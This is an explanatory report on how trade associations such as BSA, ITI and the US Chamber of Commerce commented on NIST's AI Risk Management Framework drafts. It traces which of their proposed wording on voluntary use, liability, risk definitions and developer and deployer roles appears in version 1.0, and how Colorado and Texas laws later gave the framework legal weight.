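# Trade association comments on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

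## How NIST drafted the framework and who commented

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide to managing the risks of artificial intelligence, for organisations that build or use AI systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published version 1.0 on 26 January 2023 after eighteen months of drafting in public. By NIST's count, more than 240 organisations sent about 400 sets of comments on the drafts. Trade associations, through which companies in an industry lobby together, were among the most persistent commenters. Their letters dealt largely with voluntary use, legal liability and definitions.

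It is harder to tell whether those letters changed anything. NIST published the comments but does not appear to have answered them individually, so most of the evidence of their influence is in the drafts.

### NIST and its mandate

NIST works on measurement, technical standards and tools for testing technology. It is not a regulator, so it cannot fine a company or order a product off the market. Its guidance binds a private firm only if a legislature, a court or a contract requires the firm to follow it.

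In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress gave NIST's director two years from 1 January 2021 to work with public and private organisations on a "voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". The framework had to provide standards, guidelines and best practices for developing such systems, assessing their trustworthiness and mitigating their risks. It also had to establish common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness, such as explainability (roughly, how well people can understand why a system produced a given output). NIST finished the framework 25 days after the deadline.

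Congress had decided that the framework would be voluntary and contain common definitions before any association wrote a letter. Anyone who credits lobbying for either feature would need to account for that decision.

### What the framework contains

Part 1 of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) explains how an organisation might think about AI risk and lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy protection, and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. NIST leaves the question of how much risk an organisation should accept to existing law and sector rules and, where those give no answer, to the organisation's own reasonable judgement.

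Part 2 contains the Core, which groups the recommended outcomes under four functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities and culture, and applies across the other three. Map covers identifying the setting in which a particular system will operate and what could go wrong there. Measure covers analysing and tracking those risks, and Manage covers ranking and acting on them.

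The functions are divided into categories, and the categories into 72 subcategories. The first, Govern 1.1, reads: "Legal and regulatory requirements involving AI are understood, managed, and documented." NIST typically describes the outcome an organisation should reach but not how to reach it. A hospital that adopts Govern 1.1 still has to work out which laws apply, who keeps the record and how often someone checks it.

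The Playbook is an online companion to the framework. The draft of August 2022 offered suggested actions, references and advice on documentation, as Insights Association's *NIST Proposes a Risk Management Approach for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reported, but only for the Map and Govern functions. The first complete version came out on 30 March 2023. NIST committed to reviewing comments on the Playbook twice a year, while the framework is due for a formal review, with outside input, no later than 2028. NIST can therefore add a commenter's suggestion to the Playbook without changing the framework.

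### From request for information to version 1.0

Before drafting the framework, NIST sought public input through a request for information (RFI), published in the Federal Register (2021), the US government's daily journal. It invited comments on twelve topics and listed eight attributes it wanted the framework to have. These included being voluntary and non-prescriptive, providing common definitions, using plain language, and suiting organisations of any size and sector. The framework was also to be "law- and regulation-agnostic", so that organisations could use it under any legal regime. NIST suggested that the framework might sort outcomes into functions, categories and subcategories, as its earlier cybersecurity and privacy frameworks do.

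The dates of the main texts come from NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), the agency's web page for the project.

| Date | What NIST published | Comments due |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July 2021 | Request for information | 15 September 2021 (first set for 19 August) |
| 15 October 2021 | Summary of the responses | – |
| 13 December 2021 | Concept paper | 25 January 2022 |
| 17 March 2022 | Initial draft | 29 April 2022 |
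| 18 August 2022 | Second draft, with a draft Playbook | 29 September 2022 |
| 26 January 2023 | Version 1.0 | – |

NIST held three workshops while drafting the framework, in October 2021, March 2022 and October 2022. In July 2024 it added a profile that applies the framework to generative AI.

The longer deadline for the RFI mattered to industry. NIST announced the extension on 24 August 2021, five days after the original deadline, and said in the Federal Register notice *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021) that it was responding to stakeholders' requests for more time. About two thirds of the responses on NIST's list are dated after 19 August, including letters from five of the six associations that went on to comment most steadily.

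### The associations and the other commenters

Those six represent overlapping parts of American business. BSA | The Software Alliance represents software companies, mainly those that sell to other businesses. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) represents a wider range of technology companies, including hardware, software and internet services companies. The US Chamber of Commerce is a federation of businesses from every sector, and its Technology Engagement Center (C_TEC) handled its work on the AI RMF. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) represents makers and sellers of consumer electronics, CTIA represents the wireless industry, and ACT | The App Association represents small software developers and makers of connected devices.

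All six associations appear on each of NIST's three online lists of commenters. The first, *Comments Received for RFI on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, has 106 entries, two of them from ACT. It also includes companies such as Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft, and university researchers from Carnegie Mellon, Georgetown and Berkeley. Several civil liberties and civil rights groups also commented: the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), Color of Change and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project.

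The mix of commenters changed in 2022. NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) lists the associations alongside OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Berkeley researchers, but none of the civil liberties groups that had answered the RFI. Of those groups, only EPIC returned for the second draft. NIST's *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* also lists the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, neither of which had answered the RFI, along with Amazon Web Services, Hugging Face, Visa and Mastercard. The associations therefore faced less organised opposition in the written comments on the first draft than at any other stage for which a list exists.

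NIST invited comments on the concept paper, but this is the one round for which no list of commenters seems to be online, so the record has to come from the commenters themselves. BSA (2022) and Auto Innovators (2022), the carmakers' association, both filed on the last day, 25 January 2022. *FLI Response to NIST Concept Paper* (2022), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, bears the same date. ITI, CTIA and researchers at UC Berkeley each mentioned their own concept paper comments in later letters, which means that ITI and the Berkeley researchers commented in all four rounds. It is unclear whether the Chamber, CTA and ACT commented on the concept paper.

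The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is a prominent technology association more than fifty years old, and CCIA (2026) describes its members as "a broad cross-section of communications and technology firms". It is on none of the three lists, so it did not comment on the RFI, the initial draft or the second draft. It may have commented on the concept paper. Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, is also on none of the lists but has said it commented on that paper. In February 2024, a year after version 1.0 was released, CCIA (2024) urged NIST to address deployers and users of AI as well as developers.

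### How NIST answered

NIST replied to the commenters collectively only once, in October 2021, with a summary it prepared for that month's workshop. The summary grouped the 106 responses by theme, quoted some of them, and identified who was quoted in endnotes.

Endnotes 4 and 5 in the summary appear to swap the Chamber and the Berkeley researchers. The summary credits the Chamber with a passage about catastrophe, but the letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) contains no such passage. UC Berkeley (2021) warned that AI systems could bring about global disasters through misuse, accidents or other failures. The passage that the summary credits to Berkeley, on the benefits of "safe, ethical, and effective" AI systems, is in the Chamber's letter. The slip is small, but someone relying on the summary alone would wrongly conclude that America's largest business lobby had raised catastrophic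 AI risk with NIST in 2021.

After that, NIST described its use of comments only in general terms. It said the initial draft built on the concept paper and the RFI. When the second draft came out, NIST said it had drawn on feedback on the first draft and discussions at the March workshop, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site on federal business. *AI RMF Development* (2021), NIST's running record of the project, lists the drafts, the workshops and the October summary, but mentions no document in which NIST accepted or rejected the comments one by one. Agencies generally have to respond to significant comments when they write binding regulations, but NIST had no such duty because it was writing voluntary guidance.

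### Inferring influence from the drafts

Without replies, one can look for a letter's influence by comparing the wording NIST published before it with the next draft, to see whether the text moved toward the letter's request. The earlier wording matters because a letter cannot have caused text that was already in print.

In its RFI letter, ACT | The App Association supported a framework that would be "prioritized, flexible, risk-based, outcome-focused, and cost-effective". That phrase comes word for word from the NIST notice ACT was answering, so its appearance in a later draft would not be evidence of ACT's influence. The same applies to the Chamber's support for a voluntary, non-prescriptive framework, because NIST had already announced that it intended to produce one when the Chamber wrote.

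A change between drafts can have more than one source. In the RFI, NIST called privacy and safety "characteristics" of trustworthy AI but called transparency, fairness and accountability "principles", without explaining the difference. The Chamber and the Berkeley researchers both asked NIST to clarify it, in letters of the same date. Version 1.0 puts all of these in a single list of seven characteristics. Someone may well have persuaded NIST to make the change, but the letters don't show whether it was the Chamber, Berkeley, both, or a NIST employee who had noticed the problem independently. Comments from member companies make influence even harder to trace. Microsoft and Workday belong to BSA and also filed in their own names in all three listed rounds, so NIST may have received a BSA request from its members too.

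Some of these channels left no written record. In version 1.0, NIST credited public forums and "many small group meetings" as well as written comments. In those meetings, an association could have won a point that it barely mentioned in its letter, or lost one that it argued strongly there.

Unchanged wording is also hard to interpret, because commenters asked for opposite changes and NIST may have ignored both sides or decided that they cancelled out. The Chamber objected to the RFI listing "avoiding" risk as a possible response, arguing that no technology can meet such a standard. The Berkeley researchers wanted NIST to encourage organisations to consider avoiding some AI systems altogether, and a year later the ACLU asked for fuller guidance on whether to build or deploy AI at all.

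Claims of credit do little to establish who influenced the AI RMF. On the day of its release, BSA declared in *NIST Risk Management Framework Promotes Responsible AI Development* (2023) that it "constructively builds upon" BSA's own framework for trustworthy AI. That statement describes a resemblance, which BSA had an interest in finding. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, likewise thanked NIST for incorporating many of its earlier comments. Both organisations may be right, and they may be referring to the same changes.

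The chart BSA filed with its letter on the initial draft is more useful than its press release. It compares BSA's own framework with NIST's, practice by practice. BSA coloured each row green where the two were comparable, yellow where NIST needed more detail and red where NIST's framework lacked the practice. The yellow and red rows show what BSA thought was missing in the spring of 2022. If NIST filled one of those gaps in the second draft, and no other commenter had asked for the change, that would be about the strongest evidence of BSA's influence this method can provide.

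It is easier to show that a comment failed to change the framework. In its comments on the second draft, ITI was still asking for another core function, "Respond". NIST did not adopt it, and the core functions in version 1.0 are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

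## Voluntary use and legal liability

NIST had already promised that the framework would be voluntary, so the associations were mostly asking it to keep that promise. How much the promise helped their members depends on what "voluntary" means, because a company can lose a lawsuit for ignoring guidance that it wasn't required to follow.

### What "voluntary" can mean

Suppose a lender scores loan applicants with an AI model and has never looked at the AI RMF. The model turns down applicants from one ethnic group more often than equally creditworthy applicants from other groups, and a woman it rejected sues the lender.

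No federal statute requires a private lender to follow the AI RMF, so a lender that ignores it breaks no rule. That lender may still be breaking the law against discrimination in lending, which applies whether or not a lender manages its AI risks.

A contract can take that freedom away. If the lender runs a loan scheme for a government agency and has promised the agency to follow the AI RMF, ignoring the framework is a breach, and the agency could bring a claim. The rejected applicant usually could not, because she is not a party to the contract.

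A court can also give the framework weight even if nobody agreed to follow it. Negligence claims depend on whether the defendant took reasonable care, and American courts often admit industry standards as evidence of that. Rafal Fryc argues in *Incentives or Obligations*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum, that courts already use frameworks like the AI RMF in this way, but the cases Fryc cites on the standard of care don't show that. They are a 2000 South Carolina decision involving a school district and a 2012 Florida federal decision involving a cruise line, both from well before the AI RMF existed.

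Still, the prediction is reasonable. The applicant's lawyer could point to Measure 2.11, under which organisations evaluate fairness and bias and document the results, and ask why the lender never did so. That would help most if the applicant pleads negligence, since a discrimination claim may depend on how the model affected applicants rather than how careful the lender was. Following the framework would not automatically clear the lender either. One exception Fryc lists is a company that met industry standards but knew of a remaining risk and neither warned of it nor fixed it.

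Finally, a legislature can leave the framework optional but reward companies that use it, for instance with an affirmative defence, which defeats or limits a claim if the defendant proves it. In a state with such a law, the lender would have been free to ignore the AI RMF but would have given up the defence.

### What the associations asked for

In *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework Request for Information* (2021), its response to the RFI, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's C_TEC argued that the framework should stay voluntary and non-prescriptive, mainly because AI has too many uses for one set of rules and because a voluntary framework could develop along with the technology.

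In the same letter, C_TEC objected to "avoiding" risk, taking the word as a demand to eliminate risk, much like a demand for error-free software. This was probably a misreading, because in risk management, avoiding a risk ordinarily means not doing the thing that creates it. For example, a lender avoids the risk of a biased credit model by not using a credit model.

NIST kept the word in version 1.0, where Manage 1.3 lists mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting as possible responses to a risk. But NIST also wrote that trying to eliminate negative risk entirely "can be counterproductive in practice", which is close to what C_TEC wanted it to acknowledge. Where a system presents unacceptable risks, version 1.0 recommends that development and deployment stop until the organisation can manage them, a firmer position than the Chamber might have liked.

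C_TEC also warned NIST against "premature requirements" based on ideas it considered immature, such as explainability, auditability and "error-free algorithms". It wanted NIST to focus for now on concrete harms such as unlawful discrimination. NIST could hardly have followed this advice on explainability, because Congress had told it to define the term. Version 1.0 defines it, and Measure 2.9 recommends that organisations explain, validate and document their models.

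A milder version of this complaint had more success. In its letter on the second draft, *CTEC RFI Response RMF 9 29 22* (2022), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's C_TEC asked NIST to encourage developers to test different transparency tools together with deployers. It also asked NIST to consider what transparency measures cost the organisations that adopt them. Both points are in version 1.0, the first almost word for word. ITI made similar requests, but in wording further from NIST's. A member company may have sent NIST the same sentence, so it is not certain that the Chamber's request led to the wording. Even so, this is unusually good evidence that an association's request changed the text, although the change was small.

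The Chamber's C_TEC asked NIST not to apply duplicate standards to banks, which regulators already supervised closely, and pointed to SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's guidance on managing the risks of models. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA) made a similar argument for insurers a year later. In its *Comments on Second Draft NIST AI RMF*, it called the draft "increasingly prescriptive" and wanted NIST to make clear that its tables of outcomes were "just suggestions, at most". NIST exempted neither sector, but it told organisations to follow existing sector rules on risk and wrote that the actions in the Core "do not constitute a checklist".

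In its April 2022 letter, BSA called the AI RMF "an inherently non-regulatory instrument" but thought it could inform future regulation and help companies comply with emerging laws abroad. The law firm Faegre Drinker noted in *NIST Releases New Draft of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework for Comment* that legislators and regulators had already built binding rules on earlier NIST frameworks, such as New York's 2017 cybersecurity regulation for financial companies.

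The U.S. Chamber of Commerce was warier, and in its *C TEC RFI RMF Initial Draft* (2022) it asked NIST to avoid policy judgments and not to replicate regulatory standards, so that organisations could incorporate whatever rules emerged later. It was particularly worried about references to auditors in NIST's draft. It wanted a disclaimer to ensure that the AI RMF was "law and regulation agnostic", and a statement that companies could audit their own systems. By September it was asking NIST to replace "auditing" in the Playbook with a word such as "assessment". Version 1.0 has no disclaimer about audits, but it still lists "law- and regulation-agnostic" among the framework's attributes, as the RFI had, and Measure 1.3 accepts assessments by internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers.

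The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) came closest to describing how a regulator might use the framework. CTA and C_TEC both asked NIST to keep discussing with stakeholders how the Govern outcomes "would be demonstrated", but only CTA's *Comments on NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) included the words "to regulators" in that sentence. CTA evidently expected that an official might one day ask a company to prove it had followed a voluntary framework. The two letters share several other phrases, so the associations may have worked from a common draft. If they did, NIST had less reason to count them as two independent opinions.

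### Little mention of liability

The associations said very little about what might happen in court. Nine letters that the Chamber, BSA, ITI, CTA and APCIA sent NIST between September 2021 and September 2022 do not contain the phrase "standard of care". The Chamber's three letters and BSA's letters on the initial draft and the second draft (BSA, 2022) do not mention legal liability or safe harbours (rules that shield a company from liability if it meets certain conditions).

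Only ITI directly advised NIST on how to handle liability. ITI (2021) did not believe that NIST "should necessarily address issues of liability" in the framework, but thought it important to consider how existing product liability regimes might work for AI. It cited the European Commission, which was considering whether to revise the EU's product liability rules for new technologies. ITI did not explain how NIST should consider liability without addressing it, and its letter on the second draft does not discuss the subject.

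CTA and APCIA wanted protection from liability, though each spent only a sentence or two on the idea. CTA repeated a suggestion published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, that safe harbours could give developers and operators more certainty. It added that methods for removing bias should fall within "a broad immunity", to give companies an incentive to use them. A footnote cited Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. APCIA wrote that organisations using the AI RMF "should be considered for a safe harbor".

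NIST had no power to grant either request. It could have written that the AI RMF does not define reasonable care and that ignoring it is not evidence of negligence. A court would not have had to accept that, but the lender's lawyer could have quoted it. The associations did not ask for such a sentence in any of the nine letters. Perhaps they thought the word "voluntary" was enough, or perhaps their members expected to follow the framework and saw their compliance as useful evidence for their own defence.

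The word "liability" appears once in version 1.0, in an appendix's list of what impact assessors examine. This is what ITI preferred, but a measurement and standards agency would probably have avoided the subject anyway.

### Which systems to assess

A company that adopts the AI RMF still has to decide how many of its systems to put through it. BSA pointed out in April 2022 that word processors use AI to recognise fonts and email systems use it to detect spam, and that no organisation could assess every such feature. It wanted NIST to help organisations, especially those with few resources, to identify the "consequential" systems they should assess first. It suggested three questions:

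- Is the system vital to the organisation's ability to operate?
- Might its use have legal effects on people, or determine whether they are eligible for important opportunities in life?
- Could it pose a risk of significant physical or psychological injury, or otherwise threaten someone's human rights?

The lender's credit model is consequential under the second question. A spam filter probably isn't under any of them.

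ITI wanted to leave more to the organisation. In its comments on the second draft, it proposed a new category or subcategory under Govern in which each organisation would decide which of its systems the AI RMF covers. It separately asked for criteria to help organisations judge how risky a use was. Without such criteria, the lender could have left out its credit model and still said it followed the AI RMF. An outsider could have used BSA's questions to check that decision.

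NIST adopted neither proposal as written. Under Govern 1.3, an organisation has procedures for deciding how much risk management it needs, based on its own tolerance for risk. Under Govern 1.6, it has a way to inventory its AI systems. An organisation that does both can spend very little effort on its spam filter, but its inventory will at least include its credit model.

ITI had more success with a related request. Since the concept paper, it had asked NIST to distinguish systems that affect people from those that do not, such as systems that analyse weather data, and it complained that the second draft still fell short. In version 1.0, NIST wrote that priorities may differ between systems that interact directly with humans and those that do not. It suggested a lower initial priority for systems that interact only with other computers and learn from non-sensitive data, such as data from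 the physical environment, but cautioned that these systems can still have social or safety effects later. Other commenters may have wanted the same distinction, but the timing and the similar example suggest that ITI's comments influenced the change.

### State laws that gave the framework legal effect

After NIST released version 1.0, state legislatures began passing laws that affected how voluntary the framework was in practice. Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, became law in 2024 and covered "high-risk" AI systems used in important decisions about people. Deployers had to use reasonable care and could demonstrate it with a risk management programme consistent with the AI RMF, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

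Fryc describes the act as both a mandate and an incentive. It required deployers, such as the lender, to have a programme that aligned with the AI RMF, ISO 42001 (an international standard for managing AI) or another recognised framework. It also gave companies that complied an affirmative defence if the state attorney general took action against them.

The act never took effect. Many in the technology industry objected that it would lead companies to avoid doing business in Colorado, as Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* recounts. Elon Musk's xAI and the US Department of Justice challenged it, and a federal court stayed enforcement in April 2026, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026). On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which had passed the House by 57 votes to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1, LawFuel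 reported. The new law has no duty of reasonable care, no mandatory risk management programme and no affirmative defences, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* explains.

As of December 2026, neither Colorado law is in effect. The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's legal challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) notes that the new law covers lending and drops the old act's conditional exemptions for federally regulated businesses. Colorado lenders will have new transparency and documentation duties, but adopting the AI RMF will not give them a defence under the statute.

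Texas's HB 149, in force since 1 January 2026, gives companies an incentive to follow a recognised AI risk management framework but does not require them to. It protects a defendant that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. Fryc describes this affirmative defence more broadly, as available to developers and deployers that comply with the AI RMF or another recognised framework. Only the attorney general can enforce the statute, so the rejected loan applicant could not sue under it, and the defence would not help the lender against her other claims.

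Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would go further and shield companies from product liability suits if they meet certain conditions, Fryc reports. For deployers, the main condition is having a risk management framework that incorporates external standards. APCIA suggested something close to this in one sentence of a 2022 letter to NIST, but that is poor evidence that it influenced the state bills.

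### Whether voluntary guidance has enough force

Critics who think voluntary guidance is too weak can cite NIST's own concession in version 1.0 that risk management needs accountability and the right incentives, which "use of the AI RMF alone" will not provide. A lender may even have a reason not to test its model for bias, because a documented finding could become evidence against it. Colorado's act would have supplied some of the missing incentives. Legislators tried and failed to amend it in 2025, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), and later repealed much of it before any company had to comply.

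The industry mainly replied that binding rules would come too early. ITI argued in 2021 that AI standards were much less mature than cybersecurity standards had been when NIST wrote its cybersecurity framework. It added that many harms were still unknown, and that a prescriptive approach might hold back uses of AI whose problems developers could solve as the technology matured. C_TEC complained that a growing patchwork of local, state, federal and international rules already made AI risks harder to manage.

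The argument about immature standards was fairly strong in 2021, but it only supports delaying binding rules, and it weakens as standards such as ISO 42001 appear. It also doesn't solve the problem of incentives. A safe harbour would give companies a reason to follow the AI RMF, but if it were as broad as APCIA's wording allows, the rejected applicant could lose her claim against a lender that had followed the framework and still used a biased model.

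## Definitions of risk and of who is responsible for it

The associations argued at length about what counts as a risk, which company in a supply chain should deal with it, and who should check that company's work. BSA and ITI often sent NIST replacement wording on these points, and NIST appears to have used some of it. The associations mostly did not discuss liability.

The clearest cases come from two letters on the second draft, BSA's of 28 September 2022 and ITI's *Response to NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) Second Draft*. The wording in the last column of this table was new in version 1.0.

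| Subject | Second draft | Association's wording | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks nobody can measure | Poorly understood risks are hard to measure | ITI: this does not imply "high or infinite risk" | This does not imply "either a high or low risk" |
| Measurement methods | No mention of consensus | ITI: "current lack of industry consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" | "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" |
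| Deployers' role | They "assure deployment of the system into production" | BSA: "responsible for contextual decisions relating to how they are used" | "responsible for contextual decisions relating to how the AI system is used" |
| Feedback under Govern 5.1 | "external stakeholder feedback" | BSA: "stakeholders external to the team that developed or deployed the AI system" | "those external to the team that developed or deployed the AI system" |
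| Third-party products | Their use can complicate risk measurement | BSA: risk can emerge "both from third-party software itself and from users" who customise it | Risk can emerge "both from" a third party's product and from "how it is used" |

Even a close match does not rule out that a member company sent NIST the same words.

### Risks nobody can measure

Suppose the lender from the earlier example wants to use a new kind of credit model, and one of the model's risks has no accepted test. The lender could treat the model as dangerous until someone devises a test, or use it like any other model because nobody has shown that it does any harm.

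In its April letter on the initial draft, ITI (2022) asked NIST to note that an inability to measure risk does not imply "high or infinite risk". The second draft had no such sentence, so ITI asked again. NIST then added one that closely follows ITI's but also says that an inability to measure risk does not imply low risk. NIST's sentence is better, because ITI's would have reassured companies without warning them.

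ITI also argued that missing data should not justify halting all use or development of a technology. NIST did not adopt this argument and kept its advice to stop development and deployment when the risks are unacceptable. ITI instead got a small change to Measure 1.1. In the second draft, NIST told organisations to document the risks they "will not" measure, and in version 1.0 it added those they "cannot" measure. ITI had wanted guidance on reasonable steps for treating such risks, not just a record of them.

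The request dates back to ITI's *Response to National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) Request for Information* (2021), which asked NIST to recognise that some AI risks cannot be measured effectively and that this should not hold back innovation. A week later the U.S. Chamber of Commerce made the same request in nearly the same words, including the phrase "reasonable steps for mitigating that risk", so the two letters probably had a common source.

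NIST's sentence about consensus is even closer to ITI's wording, dropping only the word "industry" from the phrase in the table. But NIST then warned that measurements can be oversimplified or gamed, and can miss differences between affected groups. ITI had said more briefly that not every measure of risk is meaningful.

NIST also took up another of ITI's suggestions on measurement, that companies compare an AI system with the human process it replaces. ITI argued that people make biased decisions too, and that companies would lack the confidence to adopt AI without this comparison. In a new paragraph of Version 1.0 headed "Human baseline", NIST agrees that systems meant to "augment or replace human activity" need something to be compared with, but adds that such comparisons are difficult to systematise because AI systems perform tasks differently from people.

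For the lender, the baseline would be its loan officers, and being slightly less biased than the average officer would count in the model's favour. But one officer's prejudice affects only the applicants that officer sees, while a flaw in the model can affect every applicant. Elsewhere in version 1.0, NIST similarly warns that AI can increase the "speed and scale" of biases.

### Positive risk and shared terms

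NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how large its consequences would be. Those consequences can be good or bad, as in the ISO risk management standard that NIST adapted. The associations did not have to lobby for this definition because the concept paper already contained a version of it, which BSA (2022) quoted and endorsed in January 2022.

ITI liked the idea of positive risk but thought the term would confuse people, because "risk" usually suggests something bad. In April ITI asked NIST to explain the term to international audiences or to use "opportunity". The initial draft already mentioned "opportunities", so NIST's use of that word can't be credited to ITI. But in version 1.0, NIST wrote "negative risk" in several places where the second draft had only "risk", which makes it clearer when the word refers to harm.

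ITI also complained that NIST confused "risk" with "impact". UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) made the same complaint and suggested writing "potential impact" for something that might happen but hasn't yet. NIST used Berkeley's wording in Govern 4.1 and 4.2, among other places.

A better candidate for industry influence is a change that BSA requested in its colour-coded chart on the initial draft. One category in the Map function dealt with "risk and harms". BSA pointed out that this left out benefits and proposed the heading "Impacts on Individuals, Groups, and Society". In the second draft, NIST called the category "Impacts to individuals, groups, communities, organizations, and society", which fits BSA's request in both timing and wording.

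A drawback of the change is that the lender, assessing benefits and harms together, could treat cheaper loans for most customers as offsetting unfair rejections for a few. BSA's chart included a partial safeguard, analysing the benefits separately for each affected group, but NIST did not include it in Map 3.1, the outcome on potential benefits.

Both associations wanted NIST to align its terms with those of other bodies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce noted in 2021 that the European Commission, the UK's data protection regulator, the US Congress and the engineering body IEEE had produced their own definitions of AI terms. ITI asked NIST to adopt the terms in several ISO standards, or at least publish a table showing how its own terms corresponded to them.

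NIST's second draft already used a definition of an AI system adapted from the OECD and ISO. Version 1.0 adds further ISO definitions, including one for residual risk, the risk that remains after an organisation has dealt with what it can. NIST partly accepted ITI's comments on the end of a system's life. ITI preferred "retirement" to "decommissioning", which it considered only one way to retire a system, and wanted the framework to cover that stage more fully. NIST added an outcome, Govern 1.7, on "decommissioning and phasing out AI systems safely".

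NIST partly accepted ITI's distinction between systems that affect people and those that don't, and its acceptance also depended on a choice of words. In April ITI wrote about "human facing" systems, but by September it had switched to systems that "impact humans". The second phrase is better because the lender's model decides whether an applicant gets a loan, even though it may never interact with her. NIST covered both kinds of system, suggesting that one may deserve higher initial priority if its outputs have a "direct or indirect impact on humans".

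### Developers and deployers

If the lender bought its credit model from a software company, the software company is the developer because it built the model. The lender is the deployer because it uses the model and decides for what purpose.

BSA's members are often in the software company's position. If the AI RMF implied that a developer is responsible for every use of its product, customers could demand risk assessments that the developer cannot carry out. The developer may not know whether a customer uses the model for small overdrafts or for mortgages, or whether anyone reviews the rejections. The wording could also come up in contract negotiations or in court.

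BSA complained in April 2022 that the framework seemed to assume that one organisation had "full visibility into and control over the entire lifecycle" of a system. The initial draft put designers, developers, deployers and buyers in one group with the most control and responsibility. BSA asked NIST to separate developers from deployers, or to acknowledge that not everyone in the group controlled the whole life cycle. The second draft described the roles separately, but BSA repeated its complaint about the Core.

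In version 1.0, NIST wrote that people who handle one stage of a system's life "often do not have full visibility or control" over the other stages. It also acknowledged that developers often lack information about how customers may use a system. Both points are close to BSA's argument, and the first reuses a phrase from it.

BSA wanted responsibilities to depend on the model and on how far the deployer could customise or retrain it, rather than have NIST assign each task to one party. NIST did not set a fixed division of responsibilities either. It mentioned how far a deployer may customise a system, but as a factor in deciding which systems deserve priority. The lender and the software company therefore have to agree between themselves who should do what.

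BSA also proposed one sentence each for the descriptions of AI design and AI development, stating that designers "create the concept and objectives" and developers "provide the initial infrastructure", but that deployers are responsible for decisions about use. NIST used all three phrases in the corresponding part of version 1.0, moving the one about deployers into the description of deployment. This is the strongest textual match between an association's letter and the framework, because the phrases are distinctive and come from one short paragraph.

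NIST also added a statement, which BSA had not proposed, that designers carry out their tasks "so that the AI system is lawful and fit-for-purpose". If a lender uses a software company's model, the company could therefore cite the framework to show that the lender decides how to use it, while the lender could cite the framework to show that the company should have designed a lawful model.

ITI raised a related problem with general-purpose systems, which customers can put to many uses. It thought NIST's descriptions made designers and developers appear to have more control than they do, and suggested reducing the roles to developer and deployer. NIST kept design and development separate, but explained that a company offering a pre-trained model may see the model's risks differently from a company that deploys it for a particular use. It added that the deployer may not realise its use creates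 new risks.

The main objection to BSA's position is that developers know things deployers cannot find out. If the software company trained the credit model on data with few applicants from one ethnic group, the lender may have no way to discover this. BSA's own letter supports the objection. In it, BSA noted that the Map function called for information that "may only be available to the entity that trained the underlying model". BSA used this to argue for shared responsibility, but it is equally a reason to expect developers to share what they know.

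NIST added Manage 1.4 to the framework after the second draft. It recommends documenting the residual risks that a system poses to those who acquire it and to its end users. ITI had asked NIST to take residual risks into account, but had not specifically asked it to make sellers document them. NIST also wrote that developers may not be transparent about how they measured risk, and that all parties should manage risk in the systems they develop, deploy or use.

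BSA's description of deployers is accurate, since the lender does decide how to use the model. It is misleading only if a developer treats it as a complete account of who is responsible. Manage 1.4 helps prevent that, but a developer that does not follow the framework can still leave its customers uninformed.

### Auditors and external stakeholders

In April 2022 BSA asked NIST to make clear that "auditors" could include a company's own staff, because it worried that readers would take the word to mean only outside firms. NIST did not define the term in either later text, but it did replace "audits" with "testing" in a passage on how organisations check that a deployed system still works as intended. That change was similar to the Chamber's request to remove "auditing" from the Playbook.

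The outcome that became Measure 1.3 allowed for in-house reviewers before BSA commented. In the initial draft, as BSA's chart quotes it, the evaluation would ideally be done by an independent third party "or by experts who did not serve as front-line developers". The second draft and version 1.0 put internal experts first, followed by "and/or independent assessors". BSA's comments may have encouraged the new order.

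BSA had a clearer effect on the meaning of "external". It wanted "external stakeholders" to include staff from outside the team that built or deployed the system, and the new wording of Govern 5.1 allows this. For example, comments on the credit model from the lender's own fraud department count as external because they come from outside the development team.

There is a reasonable case for having colleagues in other departments review AI systems. They can catch mistakes, and a small company may not be able to assemble an outside panel for every system. But they have the same employer as the developers, and they are unlikely to know what it is like to be refused a loan because of a model.

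BSA also wanted the need for outside consultation to depend on how risky a system is, and NIST adopted much of BSA's wording in the introduction to Map. NIST then weakened the passage further than BSA had proposed. The second draft said that the function "necessitates" a broad set of perspectives, a word BSA had not proposed changing, but version 1.0 says only that such perspectives enhance the function.

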